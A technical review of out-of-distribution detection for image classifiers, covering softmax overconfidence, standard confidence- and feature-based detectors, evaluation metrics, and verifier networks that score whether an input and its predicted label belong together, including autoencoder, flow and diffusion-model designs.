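# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by checking whether the input and its predicted label belong together

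## Inputs that no label fits, and the usual ways to detect them

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognizing inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. It matters especially for classifiers, which assign every input a label from a fixed list, even when none of the labels fits. Most detectors compute a score from the classifier's own outputs or internal activations and reject inputs that score too low. A smaller family of methods, dating from about 2019, trains a second network, the verifier, to score how well an input and the label predicted by the first network (the base classifier) belong together.

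Several neighbouring fields also deal with inputs that break the closed-set assumption, which is that test data come from the same distribution as training data. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) describe two such fields in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In open-set recognition, researchers train on some classes of a dataset and hold back the rest as unknowns. In anomaly detection, the training data carry no class labels and may already contain a few abnormal cases.

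### Why the classifier cannot decline

Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, give a simple case: a network trained on pictures of horses and giraffes receives a picture of an elephant. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each of its $K$ labels. Write $f_k(x)$ for the logit of label $k$ on input $x$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

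$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The classifier predicts the label with the largest $p_k(x)$. The probabilities of the $K$ known labels add up to one, so there is no probability left for "something else", and the largest is always at least $1/K$. If the only labels are "horse" and "giraffe", the classifier labels the elephant as one of them with at least 50% confidence.

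The confidence is often far higher than that. If the elephant gets a logit of 2 for "horse" and −2 for "giraffe", softmax gives "horse" 98.2%. A clear photograph of a horse with logits of 12 and 8 also gets 98.2%, because only the difference between the logits affects the result. The exponential in softmax also turns small differences into large ratios, and Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute overconfidence to this. When they fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

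Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, locate the trouble in what the softmax probability means. A classifier trained only on known classes estimates the probability of a label *given that the input is in-distribution*, meaning drawn from the same distribution as the training data. By the rule for conditional probability,

$$p(y \mid \text{in}, x) = \frac{p(y, \text{in} \mid x)}{p(\text{in} \mid x)}$$

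For an elephant, both quantities on the right should be small. If the probability of "in-distribution and a horse" is 0.09 and the probability of "in-distribution" is 0.1, the quotient is 0.9. The classifier outputs only the quotient, without the two small probabilities that would have shown that the elephant was out-of-distribution.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove this result for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many regions and acts as a linear function (plus a constant) on each. If almost any input $x$ is multiplied by an ever larger number $\alpha$, then $\alpha x$ eventually stays inside a single region. There the logits grow in proportion to $\alpha$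 at different rates, so the gaps between them grow without limit and the top softmax probability tends to 1. The theorem needs only the mild condition that no two labels share the same linear part in a region. It does not apply directly to images, since pixel values have a maximum, but the same problem occurs with ordinary images. *Deep Verifier Networks* (Che, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, that labels the logo of an AI conference "plane" with high confidence. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) mentions a crab classed as "clapping".

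One might also train on OOD examples, but Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) point out in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* that there can be infinitely many, and that any sample covers only a small fraction of them.

### Three kinds of failure

An **OOD input** comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. Hsu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift, semantic and non-semantic. An image of an elephant shows semantic shift if its true class is missing from the label set. A pencil sketch of a horse shows non-semantic shift because the style is new but the label "horse" is still correct. Verifiers deal mainly with semantic shift.

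Semantic shifts also vary in how closely the unknown class resembles the known ones. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, imagine a classifier that separates apes from bears. A meerkat is near-OOD because it resembles the known classes, while a photographed house number, which barely resembles them, is far-OOD.

A **misclassified in-distribution input** is an ordinary input that the classifier labels wrongly even though the right label was available, such as a horse labelled "giraffe".

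An **adversarial example** is an input deliberately altered, usually too slightly to notice, so that the classifier's answer changes. An altered image of a horse still looks like a horse, and "horse" is still the right label.

A detector can catch one of these and miss the others, because they are unusual in different ways. Che and colleagues describe the difference in terms of probability. An OOD input has a low probability $p(x)$ under the training distribution. An adversarial example can have a high $p(x)$, particularly if the training distribution allows for a little noise, but its combination with the predicted label is unlikely. The same is true of a misclassified horse. So a detector that measures only how familiar the input looks should flag the elephant and miss both mislabelled horses. A detector based on confidence may catch the misclassified horse if the network gave two labels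 similar probabilities, but an attacker can make the network confident in the wrong label.

Experiments support this for the first two kinds. On medical images, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that methods that had previously done better at OOD detection did not reliably find more of the classifier's in-distribution errors. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained the same network on the 100-class image set CIFAR-100 with and without CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into one another. CutMix improved the detection of handwritten digits as OOD inputs but made the network's confidence a worse guide to its mistakes on CIFAR-100.

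The usual test for OOD detectors hides this conflict. It labels every in-distribution input "accept", even when the classifier got it wrong, so a detector scores better if it keeps misclassified inputs. Jaeger and colleagues object that most researchers in this area say they want to catch a classifier's failures but then measure something else. For tests on new classes, they propose removing the misclassified in-distribution inputs before scoring.

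### Detectors that use the classifier's outputs

Researchers compare verifiers with a fairly stable set of older detectors. For every score below, a high value means in-distribution, and the detector rejects an input whose score falls under a threshold. The first four detectors use only the outputs and are best described as confidence-based.

*Maximum softmax probability* is the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel:

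$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

The rationale is that correctly classified inputs tend to get higher probabilities than misclassified or OOD ones, even when the probabilities themselves are misleading. Their digit classifier was 91% confident on noise, but a real digit still received a higher probability than a noise image in about 90% of random pairings.

*ODIN*, by Liang and colleagues, modifies the same score in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$, and it first nudges every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score of the predicted label $\hat{y}$:

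$$S_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(\tilde{x})/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(\tilde{x})/T}}, \qquad \tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T)\big)$$

Here $S_{\hat{y}}(x;T)$ is the softmax probability of the predicted label at temperature $T$. The small change to the input tends to raise in-distribution scores more than OOD scores, which separates the two groups. A high temperature makes the softmax nearly linear in the logits. At $T = 1000$ the score is very nearly $\frac{1}{K}\big(1 + (f_{\max} - \bar{f})/T\big)$, so it ranks inputs by the gap between the top logit $f_{\max}$ and the average logit $\bar{f}$. ODIN doesn't use internal features directly, but it needs gradients through the whole network.

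*Maximum logit* drops the normalization:

$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_k f_k(x)$$

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed using the maximum logit as the score for classifiers with hundreds of labels, many of which look alike. If three dog breeds each get a logit of 12 and every other label gets far less, softmax gives each breed about 33%, as though the dog were unfamiliar, while the maximum logit stays at 12. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes a drawback, which is that the maximum logit ignores any information in the other logits. It reports that a softmax-normalized score generally gives better separation, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet, an image set with a thousand classes.

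*Energy*, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, brings all the logits in without normalizing them. The free energy $E(x)$ is low for familiar inputs, so the score is its negative:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x) = T \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)/T}$$

Ordinary classifier training pushes the energy of training data down, and energy keeps the overall size of the logits, which softmax cancels. At $T = 1$ the elephant above scores 2.02 and the horse 12.02, although softmax could not tell them apart. Liu and colleagues give a real pair: a CIFAR-10 image and a street-view house number with softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 had negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. The link between the two scores is exact. At $T = 1$,

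$$\log \max_k p_k(x) = E(x) + \max_k f_k(x)$$

For in-distribution inputs, the first term tends to be low and the second high, so adding them cancels part of the signal a detector needs. Energy and maximum logit are closely related, since negative energy always lies between the maximum logit and the maximum logit plus $\log K$. Energy is still used as a baseline. For example, *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) includes it alongside maximum softmax probability in a comparison on plant diseases.

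### Detectors that use internal features

A typical network first computes a vector of activations, the features $h(x)$, which is longer than the vector of logits. Its last layer multiplies the features by a weight matrix to get the logits. Wang and colleagues stress that this step can lose a lot of information, because changing the features in certain directions (the null space of the matrix) doesn't change any of the logits. An input can therefore have strange features but normal logits.

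*Mahalanobis distance* measures how far the features lie from the nearest class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, then score

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -\big(h(x) - \mu_c\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(h(x) - \mu_c\big)$$

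The rationale is that an input can lie far from every class in feature space and still be well to one side of the softmax decision boundary. The full method repeats the calculation at several layers, adds a small ODIN-style change to the input, and combines the layers' scores in a weighted sum. It models each class as a Gaussian, but Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that real features failed a statistical test of that assumption. Rajasekaran and colleagues consider the method good on far-OOD inputs but unsatisfactory on near-OOD ones.

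*Nearest neighbours*, the alternative that Sun and colleagues propose, makes no assumption about shape. It scales each feature vector to length one, $z(x) = h(x)/\|h(x)\|_2$, and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training example $z_{(k)}$:

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\,\|z(x) - z_{(k)}\|_2$$

An input is suspicious if few training examples lie near it. They used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100.

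*ViM* (virtual-logit matching) draws on both sources. Wang and colleagues find the main directions along which the training features vary and take the residual $r(x)$, the part of an input's feature vector that falls outside them. With the sign turned round to match the other scores, and with the features measured from a shifted origin, ViM is equivalent to

$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)} - \alpha \,\|r(x)\|$$

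The first term is negative energy. The second is a penalty for unfamiliar features, and the constant $\alpha$ scales it so that its average on the training data equals the average maximum logit. The score uses both because some OOD inputs stand out in the features and others in the logits.

Comparisons between a detector and a verifier depend on how the detector's settings were chosen. Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ for ODIN using 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset, then tested on the rest of that dataset. The original Mahalanobis method also sets its layer weights using a validation set that includes OOD images. Because the OOD inputs are not known in advance in actual use, Hsu and colleagues run both methods without such tuning, by fixing $T$ at 1000, weighting the layers equally, and choosing $\varepsilon$ from in-distribution data only. A published figure for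 "ODIN" or "Mahalanobis" may refer to either version.

### Two measures of a detector

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores above a random OOD input. Chance is 50% and a perfect detector reaches 100%. FPR at 95% TPR is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts (the false positive rate) when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs (the true positive rate). A lower FPR is better. Some papers, including those by Lee and colleagues and Che and colleagues, instead report the true negative rate (TNR), which is 100% minus the FPR, so an FPR of 10% appears as a TNR of 90%.

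Take ten made-up scores:

| Inputs | Scores |
|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 |
| OOD | 0.93, 0.70, 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 |

AUROC is the fraction of the 25 pairs of one in-distribution and one OOD input in which the in-distribution input scores higher. The OOD input at 0.93 scores lower than three in-distribution inputs, the one at 0.70 scores lower than four, and the other three score lower than all five. That makes 3 + 4 + 15 = 22 pairs, so the AUROC is 22/25, or 88%.

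The other measure, FPR at 95% TPR, requires a threshold that accepts at least 95% of in-distribution inputs. Accepting four of the five gives only 80%, so the threshold has to drop to 0.60 to accept all five. That threshold also accepts two of the five OOD inputs, which score 0.93 and 0.70, so the FPR is 2/5, or 40%.

If the lowest in-distribution score rises from 0.60 to 0.75, AUROC rises from 88% to 92%, but the false positive rate falls from 40% to 20%. The false positive rate depends heavily on the lowest-scoring in-distribution inputs, so two detectors with similar AUROCs can have very different false positive rates.

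Neither measure reflects how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and the detector has an FPR of 40% at 95% TPR. It rejects 60 OOD inputs and 495 ordinary ones.

### From scoring the input to scoring the pair

None of these seven detectors takes a label as an input. Nearest neighbours ignores labels. Mahalanobis distance measures the distance to the closest class, which need not be the class that the classifier predicted. Maximum softmax probability does depend on the predicted label, but it comes from the same network that chose the label, so a single fault can corrupt both. How familiar an input looks is also a poor guide to whether its predicted label is correct. Li and colleagues tested how well single scores could accept correct CIFAR-100 predictions while rejecting both errors and near-OOD inputs. Mahalanobis distance reached an F1 score (a balance of precision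 and recall) of 56, against 67 for maximum softmax probability.

A verifier takes the pair. Its output, the consistency score $s(x, y)$, rates how well input $x$ and candidate label $y$ fit together. Designs differ in how they compute it; Che and colleagues, for instance, estimate how likely the input is given the label. The procedure around the score has four steps:

1. Train the verifier on in-distribution inputs with their true labels. The base classifier stays as it is. Some designs also train on mismatched pairs, inputs joined to a wrong label on purpose.
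2. Compute consistency scores on held-out in-distribution data and set a threshold $\delta$ that a chosen share of them, commonly 95%, will pass. This takes no OOD examples.
3. At test time, run the base classifier on the new input $x$ and take its predicted label $\hat{y}$.
4. Compute $s(x, \hat{y})$. Accept the prediction if the score is at least $\delta$, and reject it otherwise.

For the elephant, step 3 returns "horse". In training, that label appeared only with pictures of horses or, in mismatched pairs, as the wrong answer, so the verifier should give an elephant paired with "horse" a low score. The same comparison could in principle detect a horse labelled "giraffe", whether by accident or through an attack. A low score does not show which kind of failure occurred.

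The 95% pass rate required in step 2 limits how many of the classifier's own errors a verifier can catch. The CIFAR-100 network in the study by Li and colleagues labels 77.3% of in-distribution test images correctly. If 95% of those images must pass with their predicted labels, at least 17.7% of the full set must pass with a wrong label, however good the verifier is. A stricter threshold would catch more of those errors, but it would score worse on the usual OOD test, which counts every rejected in-distribution input as a mistake.

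## Estimating how likely the input is given its label

A verifier can score a pair by estimating $p(x \mid y)$, the probability density of input $x$ among inputs with label $y$. A classifier estimates the reverse, $p(y \mid x)$. The two estimates can lead to opposite decisions, even in a case simple enough to work out by hand.

### An example with two bell curves

Suppose that inputs are single numbers from two equally common classes, "left" and "right". Both classes follow a normal distribution with variance 1, centred at −2 for left and at 2 for right. The log density of an input given the label "right" is

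$$\log p(x \mid \text{right}) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}(x-2)^2$$

and by Bayes' rule the best possible classifier computes

$$p(\text{right} \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{right})}{p(x \mid \text{left}) + p(x \mid \text{right})} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4x}}$$

Now give each score a threshold that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. For the density given the true label this is −2.84, because 95% of each class lies within 1.96 of its centre. For confidence it is about 0.85. The classifier labels both of the following inputs "right":

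| Input | Confidence | Log density given "right" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | almost exactly 1 (accept) | −163 (reject) |
| 0.1 | 0.60 (reject) | −2.72 (accept) |

An input at 20 fits neither class, since it is 18 standard deviations from the centre of the right class and 22 from the centre of the left. But the classifier's answer depends only on the ratio of the two densities, which is enormous. An input at 0.1 is fairly typical of the right class and almost as typical of the left. The density test accepts that prediction even though it is wrong 40% of the time, so the test can't replace confidence for ambiguous inputs.

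The density test can also detect a wrong label on a familiar input. An input at 2, the centre of the "right" class, scores −0.92 with the label "right" and −8.92 with the label "left". A detector based on $p(x)$, the density without a label, would accept the input with either label.

### The autoencoder in Deep Verifier Networks

There is no formula for $p(x \mid y)$ when $x$ is an image, so the verifier has to learn it from data. Deep Verifier Networks (Che et al., AAAI 2021; preprint 2019) do this with a conditional variational autoencoder. Che and colleagues argue that $p(x \mid y)$ is easier to learn than $p(x)$ because images of one class vary less than images of all classes together.

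The autoencoder consists of two networks that train together. The encoder takes an image $x$ and outputs a probability distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over a latent code $z$, a vector of 128 numbers. The decoder takes a code from that distribution together with a label $y$, and tries to rebuild the image. Its output defines a distribution $p(x \mid z, y)$. Averaging over all codes would give the density the verifier needs:

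$$p(x \mid y) = \int p(x \mid z, y)\, p(z)\, dz$$

Here $p(z)$ is the prior, a standard normal distribution over codes. Nobody can compute this integral over 128 dimensions directly, so training maximizes a lower bound instead:

$$\log p(x \mid y) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z, y)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term on the right rewards accurate reconstruction. If the decoder's output is the mean of a normal distribution with unit variance, as is usual, this term is a constant minus half the squared pixel error. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It penalizes the encoder for producing codes that are unlikely under the prior. The bound is exact when $q(z \mid x)$ equals the true distribution of codes given both image and label.

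### Making the decoder use the label

This training does not guarantee that the label has any effect. A code of 128 numbers can store the fact that the picture shows a horse, as well as the horse's pose and colour. If the encoder puts that fact into the code, the decoder can rebuild the picture without the label. The model then estimates $p(x)$ instead of $p(x \mid y)$, and a horse labelled "giraffe" scores as well as a horse labelled "horse".

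Che and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the mutual information between code and label, which is the amount that knowing one reveals about the other. The full loss, averaged over the training pairs, is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z, y)\big] + \text{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) + \lambda\, \hat{I}(y, z)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. (Where the paper first introduces this loss, the penalty has the wrong sign. The statement in its theoretical section is correct.)

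Mutual information is itself hard to compute, so a third network, $T(y, z)$, estimates it by a method called Deep InfoMax. $T$ receives two kinds of pairs: a label with the code of the same image, and a label with a code drawn independently of it. The estimate is

$$\hat{I}(y, z) = -\mathbb{E}_{p(y,z)}\big[\log(1 + e^{-T(y,z)})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(y)p(z)}\big[\log(1 + e^{T(y,z)})\big]$$

$T$ learns to make this quantity large by giving high values to the true pairs and low values to the independent ones. If the codes contain no information about the labels, its best option is to output 0 every time, which gives $-2\log 2$, or about −1.39. Any higher value means the codes still contain information about the class. The encoder learns to make the quantity small by removing the information $T$ was using, so the decoder has to get the class from $y$.

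The weakness is that $\hat{I}$ can be low either because the codes contain no class information or because $T$, a small two-layer network, failed to find it. Even so, the penalty helps in practice, since detection became much worse when Che and colleagues removed it.

The encoder does not receive the label, although encoders in conditional autoencoders often do. At test time the label comes from the base classifier and may be wrong. If the encoder received a picture of a horse with the label "giraffe", a combination that never occurred in training, its code could be unpredictable. Leaving the label out avoids this, but it can loosen the lower bound, because the best code for reconstructing an image may depend on the label the decoder receives.

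Che and colleagues argue informally that an OOD input should get a low score. Suppose the classifier labels an elephant "horse". The encoder has never trained on elephants, so the code it outputs could be anything. If the code is unusual, its low prior density lowers the score. If the code is typical, the pair of code and label resembles a training case, so the decoder produces a horse. The horse doesn't match the elephant, and the large reconstruction error lowers the score.

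The second half of the argument holds only if the decoder produces nothing but horses when given the label "horse" and a typical code. A decoder that can also combine edges and patches of colour into other shapes might reconstruct the elephant well enough for it to pass the check.

### Turning the lower bound into a score

The lower bound is good enough for training but can be well below the true log density. For the score itself, Che and colleagues draw $k = 100$ codes $z_1, \dots, z_k$ from the encoder and average over them inside the logarithm:

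$$s(x, y) = \log \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{q(z_i)\, p(x \mid z_i, y)}{q(z_i \mid x)}$$

This is an importance-weighted estimate. Dividing by $q(z_i \mid x)$ corrects for the fact that the encoder produces some codes much more often than they occur overall. Averaging before taking the logarithm makes the result less sensitive to poor codes. For example, if two codes give ratios with logarithms of −100 and −110, the average of the logarithms, which the lower bound uses, is −105. The logarithm of the average is −100.7, because the better code contributes almost all of the average. On average, the estimate rises as $k$ grows and approaches the true log density under the model from below. Each test image needs one pass through the encoder and 100 through the decoder.

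The factor $q(z_i)$ replaces the prior $p(z_i)$. In training, the decoder receives codes from $q(z)$, the mixture of the encoder's outputs over all training images, and this mixture can differ a great deal from a standard normal distribution. The decoder is reliable only for codes of the kind it trained on, so the score should use their density. To estimate it, Che and colleagues train a discriminator $D$ to tell samples of $p(z)$ from samples of $q(z)$. The ideal discriminator outputs $D(z) = p(z) / (p(z) + q(z))$, which rearranges to

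$$q(z) = \frac{1 - D(z)}{D(z)}\, p(z)$$

For example, if $D$ outputs 0.2 for a code, the code's density under $q(z)$ is four times its density under the standard normal. The formula is exact only for the ideal discriminator. An OOD image may well get a code in a region where the trained discriminator had few training samples of either kind, so the correction could be far off there.

The threshold is set as usual, so that 95% of held-out in-distribution images pass. None of the training uses the base classifier, so one verifier can check several classifiers that have the same labels.

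### PixelCNN and Glow in place of the autoencoder

Any model that yields a value for $p(x \mid y)$ could take the autoencoder's place, and Che and colleagues tried two. PixelCNN is an autoregressive model, which predicts each pixel value from the earlier ones and the label:

$$\log p(x \mid y) = \sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, y)$$

Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible network $f$ that turns an image into a code of the same size with a simple distribution:

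$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log p\big(f(x) \mid y\big) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x} \right|$$

The last term accounts for how much $f$ stretches or compresses the space around $x$. Both models compute their log density exactly, so the encoder, the lower bound, the 100 samples and the corrected prior are unnecessary. But the penalty on class information can't be applied, because PixelCNN has no latent code and Glow's code must keep every detail of the image, including those that reveal its class.

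Che and colleagues found that both versions consistently performed worse than the autoencoder. They add that PixelCNN is slow and may ignore the label, and that Glow tended to give OOD images a higher likelihood than in-distribution ones. The claim about Glow is hard to reconcile with their own benchmark, in which the Glow version separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN, a dataset of street-view house numbers, almost perfectly.

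Other researchers have often seen flows fail on that pair. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 give higher likelihoods to house numbers than to CIFAR-10, and finds that simple images get high likelihoods in general. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) argue that flows fail because they mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate. Those relations are much the same in any image, so a flow trained on pictures of clothing gives handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing.

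These results concern density without a label. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) tested whether a label would help, using a version of Glow in which each class has its own distribution of codes. Their most accurate version classified 84% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They then compared each test image's likelihood given the correct label with its likelihood given the most plausible wrong label. The histograms of the two likelihoods nearly coincided, so no threshold on the likelihood could have picked out the wrong labels.

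This happens because the training objective barely rewards using the label. A model that maximizes likelihood is in effect learning to compress images, and knowing which of ten labels applies saves at most $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits, on average, out of the roughly 10,000 bits that a good model needs for a CIFAR-10 image. A model can still classify accurately when the label has only a small effect on the density. For the model to prefer the right label out of ten with 99.999% confidence, the log density given that label has to be only about 14 higher (in natural logarithms) than given each of the others, while the log densities run into the thousands and vary a lot between images.

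The same thing happens to the two bell curves in higher dimensions. If we give every input 3,000 more coordinates, each standard normal and unrelated to the class, the best classifier does not change. But the extra coordinates make the log density vary between ordinary inputs with a standard deviation of about 39. A wrong label lowers the log density by 8 points, which is too small to notice against that variation. The input at 20 still stands out because its log density drops by 162 points.

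This is a serious problem for any verifier that thresholds $p(x \mid y)$, especially when detecting misclassified inputs rather than far-OOD ones. The penalty in Deep Verifier Networks is one response. If the code contains no class information, a wrong label should spoil the reconstruction across many pixels and lower $\log p(x \mid y)$ by far more than 14.

### Diffusion models as verifiers

Since about 2021, researchers who want a strong generative model of images have mostly turned to diffusion models. Training adds random noise $\epsilon$ to an image and teaches a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to predict that noise from the noisy version

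$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level $t$ increases. If the network also takes a label, its average error gives an estimate of the conditional density:

$$\log p(x \mid y) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[ w_t\, \big\| \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) - \epsilon \big\|^2 \Big] + \text{constant}$$

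With suitable weights $w_t$, the right-hand side is a lower bound, as it is for the autoencoder. *DiffImaginE* (2026) uses this estimate in a "diffusion verifier", part of a system that assigns types to names in a text with the help of an image. The verifier computes the error under each possible type, and a final classifier combines those errors with other features.

Most work of this kind uses the model itself as a classifier. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes the procedure, which adds noise to the image at several levels, predicts the noise under every candidate label, and chooses the label with the lowest average error. This takes a lot of compute because the network has to run several times for every label. *Deep Generative Classification of Blood Cell Morphology* (2024) reduces the compute by dropping labels as soon as a statistical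 test shows that they fit the image worse than another label. A verifier only has to evaluate the label that the base classifier predicted, so with a thousand labels it needs a thousandth of the compute of the full procedure.

*An Efficient Framework for Enhancing Discriminative Models via Diffusion Techniques* (2024) comes closer to verification with a procedure called "guess and verify". An ordinary classifier makes a prediction, and if its confidence is low, a diffusion model picks the best of the classifier's top few labels. This corrects some errors but never rejects an input, and it doesn't check confident mistakes, such as the elephant labelled "horse" at 98%.

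Diffusion models used as classifiers have largely overcome the weakness that Fetaya and colleagues found in Glow. In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) turned the denoising process into a deterministic path from image to noise and integrated along it to compute $\log p(x \mid y)$. Their model reached 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.4% for a comparable ordinary classifier. It also gave blends of two images lower likelihoods than the originals, whereas Glow had given the blends higher ones.

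Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared generative and ordinary classifiers on five datasets in which a misleading feature usually accompanies the label. In one, Waterbirds, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. An ordinary classifier got 32% of its worst group of images right, compared with 79% for the diffusion classifier on its own worst group. They propose that an ordinary classifier can stop learning once the background predicts the label, while a model of $p(x \mid y)$ has to account for the whole picture. This would be useful in a verifier, which should not repeat the base classifier's mistakes. However, their experiments measured accuracy on inputs with valid labels and did not test rejection.

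A diffusion model that classifies well may still be poor at rejecting OOD inputs. A classifier compares the errors for several labels on the same image, so anything that makes the image easy or hard to denoise affects all the errors alike and cancels out. A verifier compares a single error with a fixed threshold, so these effects remain. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, found that a diffusion model of CIFAR-10 pixels still gives house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, just as flows did. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, point out that reconstruction error has the same weakness, because diffusion models may reconstruct OOD inputs as well as familiar ones, or better. They combine the error with the sensitivity of the network's internal features and gain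 about 6 points of average AUROC over the strongest earlier methods. Both results are for models without labels, but a label carries so few bits of information that adding one is unlikely to be enough.

An obvious repair is to subtract the log density without a label, so that the difficulty of the image cancels. But by Bayes' rule

$$\log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)$$

If $p(x)$ is the mixture of the known classes, the right-hand side is the log confidence, apart from a term for the class's frequency, so the input at 20 would pass again. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* avoids this by correcting the likelihood with an estimate of the image's complexity that does not depend on the known classes.

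Some applications use the conditional error directly as a rejection score. *Diffusion-Based Multi-Class Normality for OOD Detection* (2026) applies this to printed patterns that protect products against counterfeiting. Its network trains only on authentic prints, with the printer's name as the label, and a large reconstruction error marks a print as suspect.

### Densities of features, and of input and output together

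Ding and colleagues' solution is to train a small diffusion model on feature vectors $h(x)$ from a pretrained image network instead of on pixels. Training takes about 12 minutes on one graphics card. One version estimates $p(h)$ without labels. The other estimates $p(h \mid \hat{y})$, where $\hat{y}$ is the classifier's prediction, so it has the same form as a Deep Verifier Network.

With ImageNet as the in-distribution data and features from a vision transformer, the version with labels reached an average AUROC of 96.4% on four OOD datasets. The version without labels reached 95.2%, and ViM, the strongest of the older detectors, reached 96.2%. With features from five other networks, using the label raised the average AUROC by 0.4 to 1.3 points, but ViM scored higher every time, by up to 8 points.

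Even the small gain from the label is probably not due to a consistency check. Ding and colleagues compute $\hat{y}$ from the same features $h$, in training as well as in testing. The label therefore adds nothing that $h$ does not already determine, and a perfect model would give

$$p(h \mid \hat{y}) = \frac{p(h)}{P(\hat{y})}$$

When the classes are about equally common, this ranks inputs in the same order as $p(h)$, so the improvement must come from an easier learning problem. To check the label, the verifier would have to train on true labels, as Deep Verifier Networks do.

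A verifier that works on features also misses differences that the features don't capture. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to separate cats from dogs, and their features overlapped so much that Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 54%. Any verifier that used those features would classify a dog labelled "cat" as consistent.

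*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) addresses unknown inputs that resemble a known class enough for the classifier to be confident. Their method checks whether there is enough evidence specifically for the predicted class, and combines this with a general measure of how unusual the input is. They report far fewer confident false acceptances on fine-grained bird and aircraft datasets.

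One could also train the features and the density model together. Cao and Zhang, in *Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, attach both a classifier and a normalizing flow to one feature network and score an input by $p(y \mid x)\,p(x)$. This product is the joint density $p(x, y)$, which ranks pairs in the same order as $p(x \mid y)$ when all classes are equally common. They reported perfect detection, even when telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. Schlumbom and Frank (2025), in *Revisiting Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, rebuilt the method from its description because no code was available. They got good but imperfect results and concluded that perfect detection is impossible on the CIFAR-10 benchmark. They also found that the classifier's and the flow's training objectives conflict, and that the features collapse unless the two are carefully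 balanced. A verifier trained separately from the base classifier does not have this problem.

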